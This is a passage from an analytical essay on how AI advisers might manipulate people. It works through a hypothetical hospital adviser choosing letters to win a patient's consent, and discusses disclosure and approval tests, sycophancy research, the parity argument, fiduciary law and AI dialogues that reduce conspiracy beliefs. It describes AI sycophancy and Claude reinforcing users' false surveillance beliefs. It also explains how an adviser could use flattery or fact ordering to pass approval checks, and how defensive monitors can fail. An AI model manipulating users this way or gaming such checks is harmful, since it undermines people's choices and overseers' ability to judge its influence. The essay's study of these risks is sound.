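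### OpenAI's rules on steering users

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, a post about the February 2025 version, OpenAI wrote that its models should help users make their own best decisions and avoid "steering users with an agenda". The October 2025 version, *Model Spec* (2025), treated selective emphasis as one form of such steering. That would cover a model that mentioned gardens and left out pain to get a signature, even if everything it wrote was true.

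OpenAI revised the document again on 29 October 2026. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which republishes the company's announcements, the new version organises the rules around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It also adds guidance on personalisation and adjusts some default behaviour, so the 2025 wording on selective emphasis may no longer be the current rule. Selective emphasis bears on honesty and human agency, but if a hospital told the model to raise acceptances, faithfulness to the hospital's intent could conflict with both.

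OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) adds a commitment to optimise responses for the user's benefit rather than for revenue. A model that kept to this couldn't choose m₃ to fill operating theatres. But the commitment alone would let it choose m₃ because the operation would be good for her, which is how defenders of nudges justify the cafeteria manager's putting fruit at eye level. The rule against steering would have to stop the model from making up her mind for her.

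## Testing influence by disclosure and by the person's later approval

A developer that forbids steering needs a way to recognise it, preferably one that doesn't require an agreed definition of manipulation. It could use a disclosure test, checking whether the hospital could tell the patient how it is influencing her, or whether the influence would still work if it did. It could also use an approval test, checking whether she endorses the influence, or the decision it led to, after thinking it over.

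### Disclosure tests

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants its AI model to behave, includes a disclosure test. Under this test, it is a warning sign of manipulation if Claude wouldn't feel comfortable telling a person how it is trying to influence them, or if it expects the person to be upset if they found out. Anthropic calls this a heuristic and a "red flag", so it isn't meant as a definition.

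As with the hidden-influence account, the result for m₃ depends on how much the hospital would have to tell the patient. The hospital could comfortably tell her that the letter mentions gardens because she loves gardening. It would be less comfortable telling her that software picked the letter most likely to get her signature, though both descriptions are true. The disclosure is itself a message, so the adviser could also forecast which true description would upset her least.

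An influence passes the stricter version if it would still work once the person knew about it. Strudler's condition, that manipulation works only because its target is unaware of something, is similar. The two versions can give different results. Suppose a nurse asks a boy about his dog while she gives him an injection. Telling him she was trying to distract him might spoil the effect, but he would hardly be upset to find out afterwards. The nurse passes Anthropic's test but fails the stricter one. A teenager who nags his parents for a phone passes both, because they already know what he is doing and it works anyway.

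### Whether nudges survive disclosure

Luc Bovens argued in 2009 that people should be able to unmask a nudge if they want to, but he thought that nudges "work best in the dark". If he was right about that, many nudges would fail the stricter test.

Bruns, Fillon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing transparent and covert nudges*, combined 117 comparisons from 23 publications. Most concerned defaults, options that take effect unless people choose something else. In one experiment, researchers set a default contribution to reducing carbon emissions. They told some participants about the default's possible influence on them, the default's purpose, or both.

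Across the studies, people were more likely to do what a nudge encouraged when the researchers had told them about it, perhaps because they took the disclosed default as a recommendation. Disclosure didn't clearly change how they perceived the nudge or the people behind it.

The evidence is weaker than this suggests, because few of the studies included a group that received no nudge. Suppose 60% of people choose an option when a default favours it, whether or not the researchers disclose the default. This shows that the default works despite disclosure only if fewer than 60% would choose the option with no default. When Bruns and colleagues limited their analysis to studies with a no-nudge group, they found no significant effect of disclosure in either direction. Defaults also accounted for 88% of the comparisons, and only two of the studies took place outside a laboratory or an online experiment.

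A default is the same for everyone, so these results may not apply to a letter based on one patient's private writing. Experiments on AI dialogues about conspiracy beliefs are somewhat closer to that case, since one condition disclosed that the AI aimed to persuade.

If defaults still work when they are disclosed, defenders of nudges can say that defaults pass the test and so respect people's choices. Critics can say that the test is too easy, because someone who knows about a default may still be too busy to change it.

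### Approval before, after and under better conditions

The hospital could ask the patient after she has decided whether she approves of its influence, or ask her in advance whether she would, and the answers can differ. A girl whose parents make her practise the piano may hate it at ten and be grateful at thirty. Someone who joins a cult may also be grateful for methods that would have horrified him a year earlier. Since both came to approve, the change of mind alone doesn't show which of them the influence harmed.

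A third version asks what the person would endorse under better conditions for judging. Anthropic uses this idea too when it tells Claude to encourage only the kinds of reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, works it out in most detail. He calls the better conditions "semi-ideal", and they have two parts:

- Someone has presented the person with all the available information relevant to the choice.
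- She has had enough time to think, given how difficult the choice is.

"Available" means available to humanity as a whole, for example on the public internet. Tarsney deliberately sets conditions that don't require the person to reason well, draw the right conclusions from what she reads or have unlimited time. Researchers could therefore put real people in roughly these conditions and see what they conclude, without first settling what a perfectly rational person would think.

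On his definition, a statement is manipulative with respect to a choice if it tends to move the person's behaviour further from what she would endorse under semi-ideal conditions. A statement is deceptive if it does the same to her beliefs. To endorse something is to regard it as appropriate in her actual circumstances. For example, a fully informed patient wouldn't need another scan, but she could still endorse having one in her actual circumstances, where she knows less.

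The definition doesn't mention intentions, so it applies easily to machines. It also doesn't require the influence to be hidden, because people can know that an advertisement is manipulating them. To apply the definition to the hospital, we need to know what the patient would do if the hospital sent nothing. As before, suppose she would accept with 50% probability.

| Message | Change in her chance of accepting | If she would endorse accepting | If she would endorse refusing |
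|---|---|---|---|
| m₁ | −5 points | Manipulative | Not manipulative |
| m₂ | +10 points | Not manipulative | Manipulative |
| m₃ | +30 points | Not manipulative | Manipulative |

Under Tarsney's test, how the adviser chose the message makes no difference. If the patient would endorse surgery, the hospital can send m₃ purely to fill its operating theatres without manipulating her. Yet a surgeon who told her the death rate because she asked for it would be manipulating her if the answer tended to put her off surgery. Tarsney accepts that his approach is about outcomes rather than methods, and he intends it for setting standards for AI rather than for judging people. Even so, it is strange to call the surgeon's answer manipulative.

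Tarsney also wants to stop AI systems from misleading people for their own good, such as by hiding evidence about a vaccine's side effects so that people form the justified belief that vaccines are generally safe. His definition only partly rules this out. If someone would reach that belief after reading all the evidence, hiding some of it moves her towards the same belief. By his definition, the system would be deceiving her about the side effects, but not about whether vaccines are generally safe.

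### When approval is one of the effects

Suppose someone asks the patient, a week after the hospital's message, whether she approves of how the hospital influenced her. Her approval is good evidence that the influence was acceptable only if she would have been less likely to approve of unacceptable influence. But the message affects her later approval as well as her decision, and the adviser can predict both. An adviser that selects messages to make her later approval likely is therefore likely to pass the test, whatever else those messages do to her.

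Suppose the hospital allows only messages with a forecast approval of at least 90%. The adviser considers two more letters, which are the old ones with a compliment added.

| Message | Accepts the operation | Approves a week later |
|---|---|---|
| m₁ | 45% | 70% |
| m₂ | 60% | 75% |
| m₃ | 80% | 80% |
| m₄: m₃, then "You have thought about this more carefully than most people do." | 80% | 95% |
| m₅: m₁, then the same compliment | 45% | 90% |

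Only m₄ and m₅ pass. The compliment has only made patients think better of the letter, without changing anyone's decision or telling anyone more about the operation. A hospital can now send m₄ if it wants more operations or m₅ if it wants fewer.

As with m₃ and m₁, at least 35 in 100 such patients would accept after letter m₄ and refuse after letter m₅. Five would disapprove of m₄ and 10 of m₅, so at least 20 would decide differently depending on the letter and approve of whichever one they received. The hospital therefore can't use their approval to determine which letter it should have sent.

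Tarsney's version avoids the simplest form of this problem because it relies on what the patient would endorse under semi-ideal conditions, which needn't depend on m, rather than on how she feels after reading m. But all the available information about a major operation would take months to read, so someone has to create those conditions by selecting, summarising and ordering it. If the adviser does this, it can forecast how its choices will affect her considered judgement and select for a particular result.

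Suppose a patient has a 70% chance of endorsing surgery if she reads about recovery before deaths, but only a 45% chance if she reads the same pages in the opposite order. The adviser could put recovery first and then accurately report that most patients like her endorse surgery once they have seen everything. A perfect reasoner might reach the same conclusion in either order, but requiring perfect reasoning would bring back the disputes about rationality that Tarsney's modest conditions were meant to avoid.

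### What people approve of in practice

A system can learn to win approval without predicting what each person will approve of. Training chatbots on human ratings can encourage sycophancy, a tendency to put agreement or flattery ahead of accuracy. Mrinank Sharma and others found in 2023 that language models tend to give answers that users rate favourably rather than true ones. Cheng and colleagues found in 2025 that people who discussed their real conflicts with a sycophantic AI became less willing to repair the relationship.

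Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), at Anthropic and elsewhere, have since looked for related harms in ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?*, they used AI classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs of what they call disempowerment. They count people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

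Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorting someone's beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In some of these, Claude told users that everyday coincidences proved people were spying on them. In other cases, where the risk was to users' actions, Claude wrote romantic messages word for word and advised users how many hours to wait before sending them. Some users sent such messages and regretted it, writing things like "it wasn't me".

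To find out how users felt about such conversations, the researchers examined more than 500,000 that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down, and compared the share of thumbs up with the average for all rated conversations.

| What the conversation affected | Moderate or severe risk of disempowerment | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements | Above average | Below average |
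| Actions | Above average | Below average |

The first row closely fits the circularity objection. Users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs gave more favourable ratings than average, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. A company relying on approval would have counted these conversations as successes.

The two low results are less reassuring than they look, because the classifiers often identified harm to people's value judgements or actions from expressions of regret, and people who regret a conversation are less likely to give it a thumbs up. Users who never realised that they had acted against their values would be missing from those figures.

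The ratings can't show that people prefer disempowering answers to better ones, because users chose whether to rate a conversation, rated it as a whole, and never saw what else Claude could have written. Sharma and colleagues also say that people may have a lasting wish to defer to someone else, which wouldn't always be a mistake.

The researchers then tested what happens when a system selects for approval directly. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering answers and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 produce 32 replies to each. A preference model, trained to score replies roughly as people would, picked the best. Choosing from more replies did not substantially change the share of chosen replies that were disempowering. The preference model had been trained to favor honest and harmless replies as well as helpful ones, so its scores didn't simply copy users' ratings. The result suggests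 that selecting for approval doesn't always make influence worse, but it also gave users little protection.

### Making approval harder to engineer

The hospital could survey patients without using the results to train the adviser or choose its letters. The results would then not push the adviser toward adding compliments. But this separation would be hard to keep up, because managers who drop the letters patients dislike are themselves selecting for approval.

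Another repair is to judge the letters by rules that the patient wrote down before the influence began. If she asked to know how painful recovery is and didn't want software to read her private writing, m₄ breaks both rules, and its compliment can't change that. But a patient who asks only for figures may discover that she can't picture life after the operation and that she needed a letter about recovery. Holding her to her original rules would protect her from flattery but also stop her from learning what she needs.

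People who never received the letter could judge it instead, with access to all the possible messages and forecasts. A compliment to the patient would have little effect on them. But they might not share her love of gardening, and could dismiss the last part of m₃ as decoration when it was what she most wanted to know. It would help if they also read her own account of what she hopes the operation will do for her. If the same panel judged every letter, the adviser could learn what the panel likes and choose messages to match.

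The hospital could also require that the patient still approve after seeing the strongest argument for refusing. After m₄, it would show her that argument, including the six painful weeks of recovery, and ask again. If she had approved only because she didn't know about the pain, she would probably change her mind. As with opposed advisers, though, the result could depend on the arguer's skill. A weak opponent would miss the main objection, and a very persuasive one could talk her out of a sound decision.

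To guard against an adviser that always puts recovery first, the hospital could check whether approval holds when patients consider the facts in different orders. Even five facts have 120 possible orders, too many to test on one patient, so the hospital would have to compare similar patients. If patients approved in every order, the order couldn't explain their approval, but the adviser's omission of a sixth fact still could. If their answers varied with the order, there might be no single answer to what a patient like her would endorse on reflection. The hospital then couldn't use her considered judgement to justify either letter.

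Delay gives excitement and flattery time to wear off. In the 2026 persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, most of the AI's effect on political attitudes had faded months later. But waiting until after the operation would make the hospital's survey worse. After m₄, 80 in 100 patients accept. About eight of those 80 die, and nobody can ask them whether they approve. The survivors can't undo the operation, so they have a motive to make peace with it. It would be better to leave a few days between the letter and the signature, if the illness allows it, and to stop the adviser from writing to the patient in the meantime.

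These repairs work best together. For example, unexposed judges could apply standards that the patient wrote down in advance, which would make them less likely to impose their own values. None of the repairs would make approval completely independent of an adviser that had advised her for years.

### Using one AI to check another

Human judges would also be slow. Tarsney would ideally compare people's ordinary choices, their choices after using an AI system, and the choices they endorse under semi-ideal conditions. He estimates that evaluating even one model this way would take thousands of hours. Owain Evans and colleagues suggested a faster method in 2021. If an AI is truthful, people can ask it whether they would change their minds after a day of independent research. Tarsney replies that people who receive advertisements or political messages often can't ask questions, and that a capable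 system might subtly discourage people from asking the right questions.

He proposes defensive AI systems that check other systems' messages and add missing context. Such a system might attach a note to m₃ explaining that the letter leaves out the pain of recovery. Developers could train it by rewarding notes that bring readers closer to the conclusions people reach after long inquiry.

Tarsney would also require AI-generated messages to come with the name of the model, the prompt and the unedited output. The prompt would be revealing if the hospital had asked for a letter that would get the patient to sign, but much less so if the hospital had trained the adviser to raise acceptances and then just asked it to write to the patient.

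Defences against manipulation may be able to keep up with attacks, because recognising a manipulative message takes about as much sophistication as composing one. Suppose the adviser writes many letters and sends the one it predicts is most likely to make the patient accept surgery. An equally capable defensive system with the same information can make the same prediction and warn the patient that the letter pushes strongly towards surgery.

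But the defensive system, like the patient, can examine only the letter that arrived. That letter may favour surgery because the adviser picked it to do so, or because the evidence favours surgery. A series of letters would make this easier to judge, since honest mistakes should sometimes favour refusal, while selected mistakes would keep favouring the same choice. On moral or religious questions, the defensive system may have no reliable way to tell a mistake from a good argument, so even a long series might not help.

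Tarsney thinks a defensive system could protect people even from a more powerful AI, because it is generally easier to lead people towards views they would endorse than away from them. Someone who misleads people usually has to tell some lies, keep them consistent and hope that nobody finds contrary evidence. These difficulties hinder a scammer much more than an adviser that tells only the truth but misleads through what it chooses to emphasise.

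The defensive system would also need information about the patient's garden to identify why m₃ works so well on her. Protecting her from a system that has read her private writing could therefore require giving that writing to a second system. If the adviser can predict her much better than the defensive system can, the defensive system may classify m₃ as simply a kind and accurate letter.

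## Does the concept of manipulation presuppose minds of similar ability?

A defensive system can misjudge the adviser's letters if the adviser predicts the patient much better than it can. The *parity argument* draws a more drastic conclusion from such gaps: the concept of manipulation applies only between minds of roughly equal ability. If so, it makes no sense to ask whether a far more capable adviser is manipulating the patient. The argument has these steps:

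1. We recognise manipulation by certain marks. The influence is hidden, exploits a weakness, or isn't the kind of influence people expect in the situation.
2. Each mark depends on what the target could notice, resist or expect.
3. If the persuader is far more able than the target, the target can't reliably notice or resist anything it does.
4. So either all of its influence has the marks or none of it does.
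5. A concept that gives the same answer in every case can't separate acceptable influence from unacceptable influence.

Some definitions support the second step. Joel Rudinow defined manipulation in 1978 as either deceiving people or playing on a "supposed weakness", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Akbulut and colleagues used a definition that also depends on the target, since it refers to her capacity to reason.

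At the fourth step, perhaps everything the adviser sends is manipulative, because the patient could never follow the calculation behind it and the adviser can use anything she cares about as a weakness. Or perhaps none of it is, since we don't usually say that a father manipulates his baby by pretending that a spoon is an aeroplane, or that a woman manipulates her dog by hiding a pill in cheese.

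### An argument that is mostly informal

Philosophers don't seem to have defended the argument in this form. The closest statement of it is in a forum post about designing safe AI, *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (Byrnes, 2026). Byrnes argues that people think of a free choice as one that starts with the person's own will and has no earlier cause. They think someone has manipulated them when the causes of their action lead back to that other person's will. If Bob lies to you about what a button does and you press it, Bob seems to be the real cause.

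An AI that modelled people well would trace all their decisions to earlier causes, including circumstances it could change. Byrnes concludes that the better you can model someone, the less sense it makes to ask whether you are manipulating them. He compares influencing such a person to balancing a pile of rocks, where nobody wonders whether they are letting the rocks express themselves.

One reader objected that people can be deceived even if their choices have causes. In the reader's example, someone tells you something false, you predictably believe it, and you act in a way that serves their aims rather than yours. Byrnes replied that this example depends on what the deceiver is trying to achieve and on an observer's sympathy for the victim. He doubts that either can give a general definition, partly because a good explainer also tries to change people's beliefs. But he wants a definition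 that a very capable AI couldn't gradually bend to suit its other goals. A definition that fails that test might still be good enough for a court or a hospital.

Byrnes's argument is also about prediction, which is different from superior ability. A wife may know what her husband will order for dinner without being cleverer than him, and a chess champion can beat a beginner without knowing which bad move the beginner will make. The parity argument depends on the persuader being able to overcome the target's defences, and an accurate forecast doesn't guarantee that.

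### Unequal people

People already deal with others who know much more than they do, and we still distinguish between acceptable and manipulative ways of influencing them.

| Relationship | Acceptable | Manipulative |
|---|---|---|
| Parent and child | Saying that an injection will hurt for a moment | Saying that Grandma will fall ill if the child cries |
| Doctor and patient | Recommending an operation that is likely to help | Frightening the patient into an expensive operation that won't help |
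| Lawyer and client | Advising a client with a weak case to settle | Exaggerating the risks of a trial in order to finish before a holiday |
| Mechanic and driver | Explaining that the brakes are worn | Dwelling on fatal accidents to sell brakes that the driver doesn't need |

A four-year-old can't check either remark about the injection, and most drivers can't inspect their own brakes. If the criteria for manipulation depended only on the weaker party's defences, we would have to judge both entries in each row the same way. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) compares superhuman persuasion to an adult convincing a child to act against the child's interests. That comparison makes sense only if we can tell such an adult from an ordinary parent.

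*AI-Powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (2026) lists advantages a conversational AI may have over a person, including greater intelligence, training in sales tactics and a record of what has worked on that person before. It treats these advantages as increasing the risk of manipulation, so it applies the concept even when the AI and the person are unequal in ability.

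The second step of the parity argument is therefore too general. Some accounts of manipulation focus on the persuader instead. Claudia Mills wrote that manipulators offer reasons they know to be bad as if they were good. The political theorist Keith Dowding proposed that persuaders in a democracy shouldn't appeal to reasons they don't accept or emotions they don't share. A mechanic can break Dowding's rule however little the customer knows about cars. It is harder to say what reasons an AI accepts, but that is because it is a machine, not because it is cleverer than the patient.

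The cases of the baby and the dog suggest that the target of manipulation needs some minimum ability to respond to reasons, not that it must be the manipulator's equal. A baby can't yet consider reasons for and against eating something, and a dog never will, so there is little reasoning to interfere with. The patient has that ability, and she keeps it when she deals with something much cleverer than she is.

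The line between rational persuasion and manipulation is hard to draw even among people of similar ability. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) says the distinction is "hard to sustain in practice" because many interactions contain both. A fitness coach might cite good evidence that exercise is healthy and also play on a client's embarrassment about his weight.

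A defender of the parity argument could reply that these human gaps are small and that other people can close them. The child will grow up and may see what her parents were doing. Another mechanic can inspect the brakes, and other lawyers can investigate a colleague. But if an adviser were more capable than everyone, nobody would be able to judge it.

This reply is better than the original argument because it compares the persuader with its judges rather than with its target. But it shows only that we might not be able to tell whether the adviser manipulated someone. The mechanic's sales talk would still be manipulative if there were no other mechanics in town to judge it.

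### Undue influence and fiduciary duty

The law has long dealt with unequal relationships, often without asking exactly how the stronger party influenced the weaker one. English courts can set aside a gift or contract obtained through undue influence, which the weaker party sometimes establishes by proving improper pressure. Courts have applied the same idea to medical decisions. In the 1992 case *Re T*, an injured woman refused a blood transfusion after spending time alone with her mother, a Jehovah's Witness. The Court of Appeal allowed her doctors to treat her, partly because of her mother's influence.

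In other cases, English law presumes that the stronger party has influence over the weaker because of their relationship, such as parent and child, solicitor and client, or doctor and patient. If the transaction also calls for an explanation, the stronger party has to show that the weaker one acted freely. The House of Lords explained in *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge* (2001) that if the relationship alone were enough, courts would have to suspect every birthday present a child gives to a parent and every agreement by a patient to pay a doctor's reasonable fee.

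*Allcard v Skinner* (1887) shows how broadly the presumption can apply. A woman joined a religious sisterhood and gave its head almost everything she owned. The rules forbade her to seek outside advice without permission. The judges found no deception, and no pressure beyond her vows and the rules. They still thought she could have recovered what remained of the property if she hadn't waited years after leaving to ask for it.

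One advantage of applying a presumption like this to the predictive adviser is that the hospital could be made to explain how the adviser chose m₃, the letter about survivors and their gardens, which the patient couldn't work out herself. Stronger parties often defend themselves by showing that the other person had independent advice, so the hospital might have to offer her a consultation with an outside surgeon. But even good advice wouldn't always be enough, since the judges in *Etridge* recognised that people can fully understand a transaction and still be acting under someone's influence. The doctrine also mostly concerns property and contracts, and an operation that her doctors had good medical grounds to recommend might not call for an explanation.

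A fiduciary duty applies earlier, because it governs how the stronger party behaves in the first place. Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, describes fiduciary relationships as inherently unequal. The beneficiary depends on someone with expertise she lacks, so that person mustn't profit at her expense without her consent. For example, a doctor who recommends a drug trial should disclose any financial interest in the drug. Erickson says conversational AI has no such duty at present, and thinks the companies behind it should have one.

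In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, Lange (2026) explains that a party with power over someone's important interests owes them a fiduciary duty only if it has undertaken, openly or by implication, to act in those interests, and they reasonably rely on this. Power alone isn't enough, since employers have it without being their employees' fiduciaries. Lange argues that companies give such an undertaking when they design an assistant to seem attentive and concerned for its users. They then owe users loyalty, care, good faith and candour, and can breach these duties even if nobody is harmed.

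These companies differ from a family doctor. *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* (2026) points out that doctors and lawyers take responsibility for a vulnerability that already exists, such as an illness or a lawsuit. Lange adds that doctors can't rewrite the terms of the relationship on their own, whereas a developer designs the relationship and can change it later. This is a reason to expect more of the developer, and it doesn't depend on how clever the AI is.

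The human cases show that one person can manipulate another without their being equal in ability. They also show that as the gap in ability grows, we rely less on the weaker party's defences and more on whose interests the stronger party served and what it disclosed. But duties of loyalty and disclosure can't fully replace the concept of manipulation. A surgeon who gains nothing by frightening a patient into an operation the patient needs may be perfectly loyal and still be manipulating the patient.

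### When being convinced is no evidence

One version of the parity argument still holds, and it concerns what the patient should believe rather than what the hospital did. If a persuader could and would convince her of a claim whether or not it was true, her being convinced is no evidence for the claim.

Let p be the claim that the operation would be better for her than drug treatment. By Bayes's rule,

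posterior odds = prior odds × P(convinced | p true) / P(convinced | p false).

Odds compare the probability that p is true with the probability that it is false. If she starts out 25% sure of p, her prior odds are 1 to 3. The last part of the formula, the likelihood ratio, is the rate at which the persuader convinces people like her when p is true, divided by the rate when p is false. The figures below are invented.

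| Who argues for the operation | Convinces her if p is true | Convinces her if p is false | Ratio | How sure she should then be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A careful surgeon | 90% | 10% | 9 | 75% |
| A good salesman | 90% | 45% | 2 | 40% |
| An adviser trained to raise acceptances | 95% | 95% | 1 | 25% |

With the surgeon, for example, her odds go from 1:3 (25%) to 9:3 (75%). The adviser is the most likely to convince her, but its success gives her no evidence either way. If she mistook it for the careful surgeon, she would go from 25% to 75% for no good reason.

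The calculation covers only the fact that she finds the case convincing. If the adviser quotes a death rate and she confirms it elsewhere, the death rate is still evidence. But she shouldn't give the adviser's case extra weight merely because she can't see anything wrong with it.

Skill alone doesn't bring the ratio down to 1. Suppose an equally skilful adviser always argues for the operation when p is true but only one time in ten when p is false, and she is never convinced unless it argues. It convinces her 95% of the time when p is true and 9.5% of the time when p is false, a ratio of 10. Her conviction is now slightly better evidence than it was with the surgeon. Fiduciary duties therefore matter for knowledge as well as fairness, because they can make a powerful persuader unwilling to argue for what is false.

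### Arguments that work for any side

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, made the same point about evidence in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, an essay first published in 2013. As a young man he read Immanuel Velikovsky's revised account of ancient history and found it obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals, which seemed just as obviously correct, and then the replies to the rebuttals. He stopped going back and forth only when he read other eccentric historians. Their theories all seemed practically proven, but they contradicted one another, so some had to be false.

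Alexander concluded that he couldn't judge arguments in that field. He decided to trust professors of archaeology and ignore clever arguments against their views, even if he couldn't find the mistake. He does this only in fields he knows little about, particularly ones with a reputation for deceptive arguments. He thinks people who are easier to persuade are right to ignore arguments more often, since otherwise any smooth-talking businessman could talk them into anything.

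Alexander admits that the policy has a drawback, because somebody has to take strange arguments seriously or nobody would discover that a basic belief was wrong. But refusal can protect people from a whole generation's mistakes. A law student commenting on the essay gave the example of *Buck v. Bell*, in which the US Supreme Court upheld compulsory sterilisation. Many able people had arguments for it that seemed very good at the time. Only Justice Pierce Butler dissented, and he gave no reasons.

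The patient could adopt Alexander's policy by ignoring the adviser's case for surgery and asking what most surgeons recommend. She should ignore the case rather than do the opposite of what the adviser recommends, because an adviser that predicted this reaction could exploit it. The policy works well only if she has a better source of advice, since otherwise she is left with what she already believed.

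In another essay, *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons*, Alexander distinguishes methods that favour the truth from methods that serve any side. He calls logical debate an "asymmetric weapon" because, in good conditions, people who are right can find better evidence than people who are wrong. Violence, rhetoric and moving documentaries are symmetric. For example, a health agency can film a smoker dying of lung cancer, and a tobacco company can film someone whose cancer came from asbestos. In the formula, a symmetric method has a ratio of about 1.

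Alexander illustrates the difference with a psychiatrist called Sally, whose patient believes that he is the psychiatrist and she is the patient. They both agree to take a drug that cures delusions. The drug cures the patient or, half the time, Sally. They can both accept this method without first agreeing on who is right.

One of Alexander's minimum conditions for a productive debate is that each person regards the other as about equally intelligent. Rough equality matters for debate, though manipulation doesn't require it. Debate favours the truth partly because each side can find the other's mistakes, so the patient may lose to a much stronger opponent whether she is right or wrong. A method can also look like logic while being symmetric, working equally well for true and false claims. *AI-Powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* warns that an AI could seem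 expert by overwhelming people with factual information, which it could do for either side of most medical decisions.

### Checking a better arguer

A more capable persuader may also be easier to check. Researchers could have copies of an AI adviser argue a thousand times for both true and false answers to settled questions, whereas they couldn't ask a surgeon to argue that often for treatments she knows to be useless. They could then estimate the AI's likelihood ratio directly. Experiments in which AI argues for and against conspiracy theories already do something similar. But the estimate might not apply to an unsettled question about one patient's treatment, and it wouldn't show whether the adviser argues for false claims when nobody is testing it.

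Checking an argument can also take less ability than inventing it. Someone who could never have found a mathematical proof may be able to check it line by line, though few arguments for surgery can be checked that way.

One commenter on Byrnes's post suggested that defences might improve along with attacks. An intelligent system that found a way to overwrite other systems' goals would probably protect itself against it first. After enough such repairs, only ordinary evidence and argument would still work. This is a plausible hope for software that can modify itself, but people can't remove their own weaknesses so easily.

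They could get help from AI instead. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) proposes an interface that exposes language models' manipulative tactics. A commenter at the online magazine The Argument suggested that if AI gave everyone the most defensible version of their own case, whoever was right would have the advantage. That seems correct if the assistants are equally good and people can judge the result. Two advisers could then argue about the patient's operation on roughly equal terms.

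But she would still be the weaker party in dealing with her own assistant. She couldn't check its reasoning any better than the hospital adviser's, so she would need it to be loyal to her. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the further problem that even when both sides can use the best systems, the companies that build and control them gain power. If one company supplied both the hospital's adviser and the patient's assistant, she might be no safer even if the two were perfectly matched in ability.

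## AI dialogues that reduce conspiracy beliefs as a test case

Few people know as much as a language model about the moon landings or the Kennedy assassination. When a model talks someone out of a conspiracy theory, a much better-informed party is changing a weaker party's mind, yet most people would probably call the result an improvement. Researchers have studied thousands of these conversations, and have also had AI argue for conspiracy theories. Both sets of experiments provide real cases for evaluating the accounts of manipulation and the tests of disclosure and approval.

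### The 2024 experiments

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, had OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo talk to Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. The experiments, published in the journal *Science*, had these steps:

1. Participants described a conspiracy theory they found convincing, and the evidence or events that had led them to believe it.
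2. The model summed up the theory in a sentence. Participants rated their confidence in that sentence from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), and the researchers kept only those who gave it at least 50.
3. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of two kinds of conversation. In the treatment group, the model received the participant's explanation and rating, with instructions to persuade them that the theory was wrong. In the control group, it discussed something unrelated, such as whether cats or dogs are better.
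4. After three rounds of conversation, which took about eight minutes, participants rated the same sentence again.

In the first experiment, belief fell by 21% in the treatment group and 1% in the control group, a difference of 16.8 points on the scale. In the second, it fell by 19% and 3% respectively, a difference of 12.3 points. More than a quarter of the treatment group in the first experiment ended below 50, compared with 2.4% of the control group. People who said the theory was extremely important to their worldview changed less, by about 6 points.

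When the researchers contacted participants in the first experiment again after ten days and after two months, belief in the theory had not significantly recovered. In contrast, most of the AI's effect in the political persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues had disappeared months later. The difference may arise because people can remember why a particular piece of evidence is weak, whereas their opinions on a policy depend on many things they will hear about again.

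GPT-4 Turbo tailored its case to what people had just told it, but it wasn't a predictive adviser, because nobody asked it to forecast how a person would respond to several possible replies and send the most effective one. The participants also knew what information it had about them, since they had typed it in themselves, whereas the patient doesn't know that the hospital's adviser has read about her garden.

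### Errors in the published data

*Science* issued an editorial expression of concern about the paper in the week ending 13 June 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026). Such a notice warns readers about possible problems while an investigation continues. According to the notice, as given in Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the paper and the published analysis code applied the screening criteria inconsistently, and a mistake in merging code had put stray rows in the public dataset. These faults made some of the paper's figures hard to reproduce.

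Costello and his co-authors had reported the problems to the journal themselves. They supplied a corrected analysis, which they said matched the original results in direction, statistical significance and size. Costello told Retraction Watch that none of the findings or conclusions would change (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

In the same article, Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, said that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments of their own. This is more independent support, because a merging error in the old dataset can't explain results from new data.

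On 29 September 2026, Costello, Pennycook and Rand added corrected files to the public dataset. These contain 2,094 records that passed the screening, compared with the 2,190 participants first reported. The main analyses use the 2,044 people who rated their belief both before and after the conversation. In the revised summary, the reduction is still about 20% and lasted two months. *Science* doesn't appear to have published a final correction yet. The more detailed results above are the original ones.

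Related experiments have used other models and other theories. *Short dialogues with AI reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories* reports an experiment with 1,224 Americans who endorsed such a theory. Those who discussed it with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet came to believe it substantially less than the control groups did. Those who began with an unfavourable view of Jews also became more favourable.

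Another team, which included Rand, tested AI dialogues on conspiracy theories about very recent events. They recruited 1,514 adults who held conspiratorial beliefs about the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump or the 2025 assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* reports that the AI could counter these theories too, even though investigators still knew little about the events. The AI's instructions included admitting when there wasn't enough information to reach a conclusion.

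### Removing one ingredient at a time

The 2024 results don't show why people changed their minds. They might have found the evidence convincing, but they might also have trusted a machine that seemed neutral, enjoyed having a patient listener, or given up because there was so much text. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, changed one feature of the conversation at a time to find out which mattered. The first of their two experiments had 1,290 participants and used GPT-4.

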